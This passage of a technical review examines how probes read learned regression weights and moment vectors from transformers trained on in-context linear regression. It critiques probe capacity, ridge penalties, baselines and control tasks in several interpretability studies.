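Some targets remain inseparable even after these precautions. One gradient step from zero gives (η/n)m, which for a fixed n is a constant multiple of the moment vector m. Multiplying a target by a constant does not change R², so a probe gets the same score for both. No probe can therefore show whether a network took one gradient step or just added up the inputs multiplied by their labels.

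More generally, if a hidden state holds Bm, where B is an invertible matrix that is the same for every prompt, an unpenalized linear probe can recover m by learning to multiply by the inverse of B. Changing the input covariance once, for all prompts, therefore does less to separate similar targets than one might expect.

Take inputs with two coordinates, and let the first have variance 9 and the second variance 1. Write Λ for this covariance matrix. With many examples S/n is close to Λ, so m/n is close to Λw = (9w₁, w₂), which can point in quite a different direction from w. But a probe only has to divide the first coordinate by 9. Networks can learn such a correction too. Zhang and colleagues proved that their one-layer network, trained on prompts with a fixed Λ, multiplies m/n by the inverse of

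(1 + 1/n)Λ + (t/n)I,

where t is the sum of the variances. The best linear probe on the moment vector uses exactly the same matrix, which approaches Λ as n grows.

The correction is incomplete at finite n because noise from the high-variance coordinates leaks into the low-variance ones. An extreme fixed covariance can therefore greatly lower the moment vector's score in short prompts. If 10 of 20 coordinates have variance 100 and the other 10 have variance 1, the score at n = 40 falls from 0.66 to 0.41. The score rises towards 1 as prompts get longer.

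A penalty on the probe also limits which linear transformations it can undo. To undo Λ, the probe must amplify the directions in which the hidden state varies least, and Emneby and colleagues show that ridge regression suppresses noise amplification along such directions. A heavily penalized probe could fail to recover w from the moment vector when an unpenalized one would succeed, so a comparison between targets should use more than one penalty.

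### Changing the covariance from prompt to prompt

Suppose instead that a coin flip before each prompt decides which of the two coordinates has variance 9. The least-squares weights are still exactly w, but with many examples m/n is close to (9w₁, w₂) in half the prompts and (w₁, 9w₂) in the other half. The probe has to use the same multiplier for w₁ in both cases. The stretching factor averages 5 and its square averages 41, so the best possible R² is 5²/41 = 0.61, however long the prompts are.

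| Variances of the two coordinates | R² for w from the moment vector, n = 40 | Limit for very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 9 and 1, the same in every prompt | 0.87 | 1 |
| 9 and 1, in random order for each prompt | 0.58 | 0.61 |

At n = 40, the share of variance that only the least-squares weights can explain is 7% without the coin flip and 42% with it, so the coin flip leaves much more for conditional probing to detect.

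Fu and colleagues used a stronger version with 20 coordinates. Half the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix were 100 and half were 1, and they chose the eigenvectors at random for each prompt. They point out that no fixed correction matrix works for all such prompts. The moment vector would give an R² for w of 0.40 after 40 examples, and its R² could never exceed 0.51. Their trained transformer still predicted accurately, so a network can learn the task on prompts like these.

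Rescaling each prompt's inputs by a random number c is easier than varying the relative sizes of the coordinates, but it is a weaker test. Rescaling multiplies the moment vector by c² and leaves the least-squares weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use this difference to show that their one-layer network does not perform least squares. But a transformer with more layers could undo the rescaling by normalizing the length of the moment vector, which is much simpler than inverting S.

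The network should also be trained on varied prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-coordinate regression. Networks trained only on inputs with a fixed identity covariance performed well on random covariances of moderate size, but failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times larger. If a probe fails on prompts that the network cannot solve, the researcher learns little about how the network solves ordinary ones.

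Inputs with two levels of variance can also produce a false positive, in which the probe recovers w perfectly from a network that never computed it. In the coin-flip example with very long prompts, two steps of gradient descent with η = 0.1 recover 99% of the coordinate of w whose input has variance 9, but only 19% of the other coordinate. A network that stopped there would be far from the least-squares weights. But if the probe also receives m/n, it can multiply the second iterate by 100/9 and subtract 10/9 of m/n. This gives 11 − 10 = 1 times the true value for the high-variance coordinate and 2.11 − 1.11 = 1 times the true value for the low-variance one.

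The trick works because a fixed combination of two quantities only has to be right at two variances. Drawing the variances from a continuous distribution prevents an exact match. Zhang and colleagues drew each coordinate's variance independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The same calculation as before then gives the moment vector an R² of n/(2n + d + 3) for w, which is 0.39 with 20 coordinates and 40 examples and always below 0.5. Later iterates can still come close to w, and telling Newton's method from gradient descent requires following the iterates from layer to layer.

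## The first experiment: decoding moments and least-squares weights in 2022

The standard probing experiment on in-context linear regression dates from 2022. Akyürek and colleagues had already found that their transformers' predictions closely matched those of least squares. With eight coordinates and no noise, the normalized squared difference between the two was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The match depended on depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

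Predictions that match a known algorithm's don't show how the network computed them, so the researchers also probed its internal activations. They looked for two quantities, the moment vector and the least-squares weights, each calculated from the first n examples. They expected versions of gradient descent and ridge regression to compute these quantities along the way.

### The network and its probes

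For the probing experiment, the 16-layer network solved problems with four coordinates. Each layer produced 80 hidden states for a full prompt of 40 examples. After training, Akyürek and colleagues froze the network and fitted probes to one layer at a time. A probe turns the layer's hidden states h₁, …, h₈₀ into an estimate of the target in four steps:

1. Multiply every hidden state by the same learned matrix W.
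2. Take 80 learned scores, one per position, and apply a softmax to turn them into positive weights α₁, …, α₈₀ that add up to 1.
3. Use these position weights to average the 80 vectors from step 1.
4. Pass the average through a function f, which outputs the four coordinates of the target.

In symbols,

estimate = f(α₁Wh₁ + α₂Wh₂ + … + α₈₀Wh₈₀).

They tested f as a linear layer, which makes the whole probe linear, and as a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and GeLU, a smooth activation function. With hidden states of 512 numbers, the nonlinear probe has about 527,000 adjustable parameters for predicting four numbers.

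The researchers fitted the scores, W and f together to minimize squared error, choosing the learning rate on validation data. The scores are the same for every prompt, so training has to find positions that work across all prompts. A probe's error on new prompts measures how well it decodes the target, and its position weights show which prompt positions it uses.

Each combination of layer, target and number of examples (n) had its own probe. One probe was trained to decode the weights implied by the first example, another the weights implied by the first two, and so on. Every probe had access to all 80 positions, including those after the nth example.

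### What the probes found

The moment vector and the least-squares weights were both hard to decode at the input layer and easy to decode deep in the network. The moment vector became decodable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. The nonlinear probe was more accurate than the linear one for both targets.

The least-squares weights are harder to compute than the moment vector, so almost any network that builds up complicated functions over many layers would make the moment vector readable first. This order is therefore only weak support for the hand-built constructions of Akyürek and colleagues, who point out that their constructions also compute the moment vector first. The layer numbers are also a poor guide to what the algorithm requires. Eight layers were enough to match least squares on the larger problem with eight coordinates, so a 16-layer network did not need 12 layers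 for four coordinates.

The plots show the mean squared error at each layer, on axes that run to about 0.06 for the moment vector and 0.04 for the least-squares weights. It is hard to judge the probes from these errors. Each coordinate of w has a variance of 1, so a probe that always guessed zero would have an error of 1 on the least-squares weights once the prompt had four examples. The same guess would have an error of 1,800 on the raw moment vector after 40 examples. Unless the axes cut off the worst results, the researchers must have rescaled the targets. Converting the errors to R² would then require the variance of the rescaled targets.

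### Why the input layer was bound to fail

Akyürek and colleagues take the poor results at the input layer as a sign that decoding is not trivial. But this kind of probe could not have done well there on any but the shortest prompts. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own input or its own label, so averaging the positions gives the probe just one weighted sum of the inputs and one weighted sum of the labels.

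At best, that is equivalent to seeing a single example. If the inputs and labels have matching weights, the weighted sum of the labels equals w times the weighted sum of the inputs, which determines w along one of four directions. With four or more examples, no choice of f could explain more than a quarter of the variance in the least-squares weights. The comparison would be more informative if the probe could combine each input with its own label before averaging.

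### Where the probes looked

With fewer than four examples, the position weights fell mainly on yₙ, the label of the last example used to compute the target. With four or more, they were spread evenly over the label positions from y₄ onwards.

The concentration on yₙ is consistent with a network that updates an estimate at each label. But it also follows almost automatically from the one-way flow of information, because the hidden state at yₙ is the only one that can depend on exactly the first n examples. So a network running a quite different algorithm would probably give the same pattern.

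The even spread makes sense for the least-squares weights. Without noise, four examples determine w, so every later label position could hold the same answer. But the probe may then be more accurate than the estimate in any single hidden state. If 37 positions held estimates with independent errors, averaging them would divide the mean squared error by 37.

An even spread is stranger for the moment vector, because it changes with every example. One explanation is that the probe did some of the adding. Suppose each label position held only the product of its own input and label, yᵢxᵢ. In the earlier two-example prompt, the first label position would hold (1, 1) and the second (0, −1). Their average is (0.5, 0), which f only has to double to get the moment vector (1, 0). The probe would succeed even though the network had never added the products together. This can't explain the results for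 two or three examples, where the probe read mainly one position, but it could partly explain the results for long prompts.

### What the nonlinear probe's advantage means

Akyürek and colleagues conclude from the nonlinear probe's lower error that the network encodes both targets nonlinearly, whereas their constructions keep the weights in fixed coordinates. The result is evidence against the network implementing those constructions literally. It is less clear what the network does instead, because a nonlinear probe can do part of the calculation itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* warns that a high-capacity probe may learn its task instead of revealing structure already there.

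The 2022 probe was well equipped to do so. An appendix to the same paper shows how a transformer's feed-forward layers can multiply two small numbers a and b with GeLU:

ab ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)).

This takes three hidden units per product. The nonlinear probe used the same activation function and had 512 hidden units, enough for 170 such products. If the transformer had only copied x₁ to the position of y₁, the probe could compute the moment vector after one example, y₁x₁, with four products, or 12 hidden units. A linear probe on the same hidden state would have an R² of 0.

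With more examples, the nonlinear probe could solve the regression itself if a hidden state contained both XᵀX and the moment vector, which in four dimensions are only 10 and 4 independent numbers. But a nonlinear probe could also outperform a linear one if the network had already fully computed the least-squares weights. The network might store their length separately from their direction. A linear probe can't multiply the two, so it would explain only 88% of the variance, while a nonlinear probe could explain all of it.

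The expected scores for the least-squares weights, with four coordinates and no noise, are:

| The hidden state holds | Linear probe, 4 examples | Linear probe, 40 examples | Best possible nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Their length and direction, stored separately | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Moment vector and XᵀX | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Moment vector only | 0.44 | 0.89 | Slightly above the linear probe |
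| Nothing about the labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After four examples, a linear probe can distinguish a network that has finished the regression and stored the result in an awkward form from one that has not inverted any matrix, but after 40 examples it hardly can. Akyürek and colleagues fitted separate probes for each number of examples, so they could have compared the two cases, but their plots show only one linear and one nonlinear curve for each target.

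The same ambiguity applies to *Seeing is Believing*, where pairs of neurons encoded the weight nonlinearly. The problem there has one example and one coordinate, so the weight is y₁/x₁. A pair of neurons that held x₁ and y₁ would also determine this weight nonlinearly, even before the network divided one by the other.

### The control with a fixed weight vector

A probe with half a million parameters might extract the targets from almost any transformer. To check this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second network on prompts in which w was always (1, 1, 1, 1), so it had nothing to infer from the examples. They then gave it prompts with randomly drawn weight vectors, as in the main experiment, and fitted the same kinds of probes to its hidden states. The probes' error was significantly higher than for the original network, even at the control network's best layer.

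The probe does not recover the targets from every trained transformer given the right prompts, so something about learning to infer w made the targets easier to decode.

The control network never needed the labels, though, because its correct prediction is always the sum of the query's coordinates. With two coordinates, the answer for the query (3, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4, whatever labels come before it. Training therefore does not reward the network for matching labels with inputs or carrying either forward. When it later receives prompts with a random w, its hidden states may have lost the information that the probe needs. The probe would then fail to recover the moment vector and the least-squares weights, along with almost everything else that depends on the labels.

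A stricter control would be a network whose task requires the labels but not w, such as a transformer trained to return the label of the example whose input is closest to the query. It would have to keep track of inputs and labels together, and a nonlinear probe might be able to estimate w from them. If the probe did as well there as on the regression network, its success on the regression network would not be evidence of regression. The 2022 control doesn't rule this out, so a network running a different algorithm might pass the same test.

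### The comparisons that are missing

The 2022 study did not report probes on an untrained network of the same shape. This matters because, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) explains, even a layer with random parameters mixes the earlier tokens in many ways, and a probe can recover parts of any variable from the mixture. The fixed-weight network is a poor substitute because it may have learned to ignore the labels. That would make it an easier baseline to beat than a random network, which still mixes the labels in.

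The study also doesn't test how well the moment vector alone predicts the least-squares weights. After 40 examples, a linear probe could explain 89% of the variance in those weights even if the network held only the moment vector. The same figure applies in the other direction, so a probe for the moment vector could do well on a network that stored only w. To show that the network held both, the researchers would have had to measure how much of each target the probe could recover beyond what the other target predicts.

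The probes also targeted two quantities that many algorithms compute, the moment vector and the final weights. Akyürek and colleagues did not report probes for quantities that would distinguish those algorithms, such as XᵀX, its inverse or the later iterates of gradient descent. Even perfect decoding would therefore not have shown whether the network inverted a matrix or took many small gradient steps.

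The 2022 researchers also did not change the hidden states to test whether the predictions would change too. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes one procedure for doing so. The researchers record the hidden states after the inputs of several examples and average them into a single vector that should represent the task. They then replace the hidden state at a new query with this vector and let the network continue its run. If the network still solves the task, the vector must carry information that the later layers can use.

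### How strong a claim the study made

Akyürek and colleagues were careful about the probing results. In their abstract, they claim only "preliminary evidence that in-context learners share algorithmic features with these predictors", which is weaker than claiming that the networks run the same algorithms. They cite the finding that late layers encode "weight vectors and moment matrices". The term "moment matrices" is misleading, because the probes looked for the vector Xᵀy, not the matrix XᵀX. One version of the abstract says that the layers encode these quantities "non-linearly". The conference listing omits that word, although non-linear encoding is the main difference between the trained network and the constructions.

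*In-Context Learning, In Context*, a later review of the field in the magazine The Gradient, omits this caution when it cites the paper as evidence that in-context learners "indeed implement standard learning algorithms implicitly". The quotation fairly describes the hypothesis the paper set out to support, but much of the support comes from the constructions and the match in predictions, and the probes add less than the quotation suggests.

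Researchers who adopted the method mostly simplified the probe. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* dropped the position weights and the nonlinear probe, and fitted its linear probes by ordinary least squares. It held out a tenth of its prompts for testing and used one probe for all prompt lengths. Its baseline was the current input alone, without labels, which is even weaker than the input layer in the 2022 study. A linear probe on that baseline cannot explain any of the variance in w, so almost any hidden layer would score higher.

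Researchers also turned to linear probes for networks too deep to analyse by hand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker contrasts deeper transformers with a single layer of linear self-attention, which researchers can study very thoroughly. For the deeper ones, the speaker shows probes for the correct output and for an approximate matrix inverse improving steadily from layer to layer, but calls the result on the slide "cherry picked".

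## Choosing and fitting the probe

Researchers who adopted the probing method of Akyürek and colleagues changed the positions the probe reads, the prompt lengths it covers and the probe's form. Changing one of these settings can affect the probe's score as much as changing the network.

### Where the probe reads

The network could hold the least-squares weights of the first n examples at the label position yₙ or at the next input position, xₙ₊₁. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* argues that the input position is more likely to hold them, because it is the only place where the network can combine all the earlier examples with the current input. A researcher who probes only the label positions could miss weights that the network doesn't compute until the next input position.

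The target weights at each position must be computed only from the examples completed by that point. The hidden state at xₙ cannot depend on yₙ, so if a researcher pairs it with the least-squares weights from n examples, no probe can recover the part that yₙ adds. Without noise, and with n no larger than d, the highest possible R² is then (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for the fourth example. This limit comes from the indexing error but could be mistaken for a weakness of the network.

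Separate probes for input and label positions can also show information moving between them. The same 2023 study trained transformers on labels that were a linear function of a fixed, nonlinear transformation of each input. The transformed input became decodable at the input positions between layers 1 and 5, depending on the network. It became decodable at the following label positions only around layers 5 and 6, and less accurately, which suggests that the network copied it there. A single probe fitted to both kinds of position would have obscured this difference.

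A smaller choice is whether to read the hidden state before or after layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state by the spread of its entries. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, point out that this rescaling is nonlinear, so it can change what a linear probe decodes. In a regression network, it could change the length of a stored weight vector but not its direction.

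Probing one position at a time is the safer default, because a probe that reads several positions together can do more of the computation itself. Like the average in the 2022 probe, a linear probe on all the hidden states side by side could add up products that the network had stored separately. It would also have 80 × 512 = 40,960 inputs, and would need more prompts than that for a unique fit.

### One probe for every prompt length, or one for all

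Fitting the probe separately for each n prevents differences in prompt length from distorting the scores. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) also did this in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, their study of a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly.

A pooled probe is still worth trying because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a later layer that reads the inferred weights from many label positions would have to read them all with the same linear map. If a pooled probe does about as well as the separate ones, the network keeps the weights in a common format. If only the separate probes succeed, the format changes along the prompt, and it is less clear how a later layer would use the weights.

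Pooling also provides more data. With 2,304 training prompts and 41 positions of each kind, the 2023 study could fit each probe to 94,464 hidden states. However, the 41 states from each prompt share a weight vector, so they provide less information than 41 independent states would.

Even a pooled probe needs a separate score for each n. In 20 dimensions, each coordinate of the least-squares weights has a variance of 0.1 after two examples and 1 after 20. A mean squared error of 0.05 per coordinate therefore gives an R² of only 0.5 after two examples, but 0.95 after 20.

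### What a nonlinear probe's success means

As with the 2022 results, a nonlinear probe may succeed by reading a nonlinear code or by doing part of the regression itself. The neuron pairs that *Seeing is Believing* reported in 2023 leave the same doubt, although the researchers found them without a probe. A penalty on long connections left only a few neurons active in their two-layer transformer, which had hidden states of 32 numbers, so they could plot neurons against the weight. The pairs were neurons 8 and 9, and neurons 11 and 19. (The paper cites Akyürek and colleagues as having shown a linear encoding, though they had concluded the opposite.)

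Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give a reason to expect a linear code. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, they argue that a feature must lie in a fixed linear subspace if the network reads it out through a linear map. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged its numbers in a circle, as transformers with linear outputs tend to do on such tasks, and the linear probe succeeded.

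For in-context linear regression, this argument covers the prediction score x·w, which the output layer reads linearly, but not w itself. The network has to multiply w by x before the output layer, and it could do that using a nonlinear encoding of w. Attention copies information between positions through a linear map, which can carry a nonlinear encoding unchanged. A linear probe for w can therefore fail on a network that computes w and uses it.

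A nonlinear probe avoids that failure, but it can compute the target itself, as Kim and Kim found when they probed transformers that forecast time series. In their main model, each token starts as a linear function of 16 consecutive measurements. Before the first layer, a linear probe for the variance of those measurements had an R² of at most 0.15 on seven of eight datasets. A nonlinear probe already performed at its best before that layer on the properties they tested, because it could recover the measurements and calculate the properties from them. It therefore could not show which layer of the transformer computed those properties.

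Even a small nonlinear probe can do part of the regression itself. Yang and colleagues used 64 hidden units, where the 2022 probe had 512. At three GeLU units per product, 64 units are enough for 21 products. In their 20-dimensional problem, a probe needs 20 products to multiply a stored length by a stored direction, which would be a fair way to read out a finished weight vector. It also needs 20 products to multiply a stored label by a stored input, which would be the first step of the regression. The probe has enough units for either. However, it has too few to invert a 20 × 20 matrix, so its success on longer prompts is harder to dismiss than the success of a large probe on four coordinates.

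If the probe is unrestricted, its success is not evidence that the transformer infers the weight vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any algorithm to any network, and reports almost perfect matches for networks with random parameters. The maps also worked on new test data, so testing on held-out prompts does not rule out spurious matches. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) looks for restricted families of nonlinear probes that still make sense when the hidden coordinates change. Low-degree polynomials are a good candidate for regression because pairwise products can combine a length with a direction but cannot invert a matrix.

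### Why an unpenalized linear probe favours quiet directions

A linear probe can also mislead, depending on how the researcher fits it. Emneby and colleagues compared probes fitted by ordinary least squares with probes fitted by ridge regression. The ridge penalty λ applies to the probe's weights and is unrelated to the λ in a ridge solution to the regression problem in the prompt.

Their analysis starts by rotating the hidden states so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. The fitting problem then splits into one small problem per direction. Let z be the hidden state's coordinate along one direction and t the target, both with their averages subtracted, and let N be the number of prompts. The probe's weight c on this direction minimizes

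Σ(cz − t)² + λc².

Setting the derivative to zero gives c(Σz² + λ) = Σzt, and dividing by N gives

c = covariance / (variance + λ/N),

where the covariance is between z and t, and the variance is that of z.

Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance will not be exactly zero. Its typical size is the standard deviation of z times that of t, divided by √N. Without a penalty, dividing by the variance of z leaves a weight of about

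(standard deviation of t) / (standard deviation of z × √N),

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter, that is, as z varies less. With a penalty, the divisor cannot fall below λ/N, and the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, the target has variance 1, and the hidden state has two directions. The network uses the high-variance direction, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the target. The low-variance direction is irrelevant. It has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sample covariance with the target is about as large as pure noise would typically produce.

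| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1.8 | 0.0001 |
| Probe weight, λ = 0 | 1.8/4 = 0.45 | 0.0001/0.0001 = 1 |
| Probe weight, λ = 100 | 1.8/4.01 = 0.449 | 0.0001/0.0101 = 0.0099 |

The unpenalized probe points mostly along the quiet direction, which holds 83% of its squared weight. This hardly affects decoding, because the quiet coordinate is too small to change the probe's output much, but it does affect interventions. If a researcher replaces one hidden state's component along the probe's direction with that of a second, the loud coordinate moves only 17% of the way to its value in the second, or 0.2% if there are a hundred such quiet directions. With a penalty of λ = 100 and one quiet direction, the loud coordinate moves more than 99.9% of the way, and R² stays at about 0.81.

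### The experiments behind the penalty

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a four-layer transformer with a hidden size of 64, which another group had trained to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, so the probe's targets were these three probabilities. The researchers fitted probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols. They then shifted the network's activations until the probe's output matched a chosen set of probabilities, and checked whether the network's prediction changed to the correct one for that set.

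The other network was Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth, scaled to have variance 1. The dataset had 8,000 prompts, and each hidden state at layer 8 had 4,096 numbers. The intervention was the swap between two people described earlier, and the correct result was the second person's decade of birth.

The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the network's output after the intervention and the correct output. For comparison, the researchers used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds directions by minimizing the intervention loss and does not optimize for decoding.

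| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | No penalty | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
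| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On the toy transformer, the ridge probe had 42 times the decoding error of the unpenalized probe but only 1/110 of its intervention loss. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. On Llama-2-7B, intervening with the unpenalized probe was no better than not intervening, while intervening with the ridge probe roughly halved the loss.

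Testing on held-out data would not reliably have caught the problem. When the researchers held out a fifth of the toy sequences, the unpenalized probe still decoded about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, and interventions with it still had almost no effect. Sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the main toy dataset contained every sequence. In that dataset, the low-variance directions had a small but real covariance with the target, of unknown origin, and least squares amplified it.

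The researchers tested whether many useless directions could add up to a useful one by running DAS within the 100 directions that carried the most weight in Llama's unpenalized probe. They found no combination that moved the output. Those directions held only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the check is less complete than the one on the toy transformer, where seven directions held more than 99.9%.

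The case for ridge regression is weaker than the case against least squares. The formula shows why an unpenalized probe is prone to pick up irrelevant directions, but it doesn't guarantee that a penalized probe finds the ones the network uses. The researchers also chose λ by intervention loss on the same data they used to report that loss. Still, they chose from about a dozen probes, each fitted only to decode, and it's striking that one of these was within 30 degrees of the DAS solution on both networks.

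### What this means for regression transformers

Neither network was a transformer trained on in-context linear regression, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is there. But the formula applies to any hidden states, and some regression studies fitted probes that are vulnerable to the effect. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, for example, used ordinary least squares. Its scores still measure what a linear map can extract at each layer, but the extracted quantity might come from directions that later layers ignore, and the probe's matrix is a poor guide to where the network stores it. If an intervention along such a probe failed, that would also be weak evidence that the network doesn't use the inferred weight vector.

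The linear probe of Akyürek and colleagues is harder to judge because they fitted it with Adam, a form of gradient descent, and mention no penalty. Plain gradient descent is slowest to adjust the weights on directions in which the activations vary little, so stopping it early works rather like a ridge penalty. Adam rescales its steps, so stopping it early may not have the same effect.

A penalty on the probe could also do harm if a regression network stores the weight vector it infers in a direction where its activations vary little. A result from Kutluozen and colleagues suggests this is a risk in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In their simulation with two hidden variables, they also trained networks to report the variables, with and without weight decay. The variables could be decoded perfectly with a linear probe in both cases, but they accounted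 for 99% of the variance in the network's features with weight decay and 78% without it. A network needs large output weights to read from a low-variance direction, and weight decay discourages those. Akyürek and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained their main regression transformers without weight decay, so those networks lacked this pressure to store the weight vector in a high-variance direction.

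### Setting the penalty

A fixed λ shrinks the probe's estimate less when the hidden states have a larger scale, because the shrinkage depends on the ratio of λ/N to their variance. Suppose one direction encodes the target perfectly and λ/N is 1. If the direction's variance is 1, the probe shrinks its estimate by half and R² is 0.75. If the variance is 9, it shrinks the estimate by a tenth and R² is 0.99. Hidden states often grow from layer to layer, since each layer adds to the running sum. With the same λ at every layer, a probe could therefore appear to improve in later layers even if the information stayed the same.

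A fixed penalty can also skew comparisons between networks. Kutluozen and colleagues probed an image model for the positions of objects and compared it with an untrained copy, whose features varied less. With a fixed penalty, the trained model had an average R² of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation instead, the untrained model's score doubled to 0.66.

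The best λ depends on the purpose. To measure how much information a layer holds, researchers can choose the λ for each layer that minimizes the probe's error on validation prompts. To find a direction for interventions, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the λ that minimizes intervention loss. In their experiments, decoding error rose steadily with λ, while intervention loss fell and then rose.

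### How many prompts

An unpenalized probe needs many more prompts than the hidden state has numbers. Let H be that width. If the hidden states are roughly normal and the best possible linear probe leaves an error e, a probe fitted to N prompts will typically have an error of about

e(N − H)/N on its training prompts, and eN/(N − H) on new ones.

The Llama-2-7B results fit this closely. With 6,400 training prompts and H = 4,096, the two multipliers are 0.36 and 2.78. Emneby and colleagues measured errors of 0.05 in training and 0.38 on held-out prompts, each of which implies that e is about 0.14. The ridge probe's held-out error was 0.28, so it decoded better than the unpenalized probe only because the data were limited. With enough prompts, the unpenalized probe should also have the lower held-out error, which would remove the only warning sign that decoding gave on this network. More data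 would also shrink the weights caused by sampling noise, but on the toy transformer even complete data did not make the unpenalized probe useful for interventions.

To keep the extra error on new prompts below 5%, the number of prompts used to fit the probe, N, has to be at least 21 times the hidden-state size, H. The 2022 network has 512-number hidden states, so each separately fitted probe needs about 10,750 prompts. These are easy to get because a researcher can generate new regression prompts without limit.

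### The score

Some studies, including *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, divide the squared error by the target's mean square instead of its variance. The choice makes no difference for the weights, because their mean is zero and the normalized error is 1 − R² either way. It makes a large difference for a diagonal entry of XᵀX. After 40 examples with standard normal inputs, such an entry has a mean of 40 and a variance of 80, so its mean square is 1,680. A probe that always output 40, whatever the network's activations, would have a normalized error of 80/1,680, or about 0.05, and an R² of 0.

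Probes fitted by gradient descent also need a rule for when to stop. Kim and Kim tested theirs every 500 steps and reported the best test accuracy in the 30,000-step run. They therefore used the test data to choose the stopping point, which makes the scores slightly too high. They also found that on one task, probe accuracy after the first layer's feed-forward network was still rising slowly, by 1.6 percentage points between 30,000 and 80,000 steps. A linear regression probe can avoid both problems because least squares and ridge regression have exact solutions.

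## Controls and baselines

A probe can reach a high R² because the network inferred a weight vector, but also because the probe did the regression itself, random mixing left the answer readable, or the network memorized a short list of answers. No single control rules out all three alternatives.

### The raw prompt

The simplest baseline is the same linear probe fitted to all the raw inputs and labels in the prompt. By the sign-reversal argument given earlier, this probe has an R² of 0 for w, the least-squares weights and the moment vector. Beating this baseline shows only that the hidden state contains some nonlinear combination of the numbers in the prompt, so the moment vector is a more demanding baseline.

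The raw prompt is more useful as a check on nonlinear probes. If a nonlinear probe does as well on the raw examples as on the hidden states, the probe can do the regression without the network. If it does much worse on the raw examples, the network must have done some of the work, though perhaps only an easy step such as copying each input to the position of its label.

Researchers can also vary the size of the probe. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) probed TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions about tabular data from example rows in its input, for the coefficients α and β in z = αx + βy. R² fell as the researchers added hidden layers to the probe, which they took as evidence that the encoding is linear. But a larger probe can represent almost anything a linear one can, so the fall must come from overfitting or incomplete training. The linear probe's score is better evidence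 for a linear encoding.

### Shuffled and random targets

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from memorization. Their probes assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using the hidden states of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing the words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

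| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but far better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Later researchers objected to the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that real words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs, while the control task rewards pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked one probe worst when the paper's other tests ranked it best. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe and not from the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists control-task baselines among its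 standards for probing studies.

If every prompt has a new w, regression prompts have no equivalent of a repeated word, so researchers usually shuffle the targets between prompts instead. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) shuffled its task parameters this way, and decoding accuracy fell to almost 0. An unpenalized linear probe on 512-number hidden states, fitted to 10,750 prompts with shuffled targets, should have an R² of about 0.05 on those prompts and −0.05 on new ones. With only 1,000 prompts, the training R² would be 0.51, even though the shuffled targets are unrelated to the hidden states. Shuffling therefore exposes overfitting and some errors in the code.

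Training a probe on shuffled targets does not show whether a nonlinear probe solves the regression itself, because such a probe would also fail on targets that no longer depend on the prompt. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets. With enough data, the shuffled probe learns to predict the average, and the percentage equals 100 × (1 − R²).

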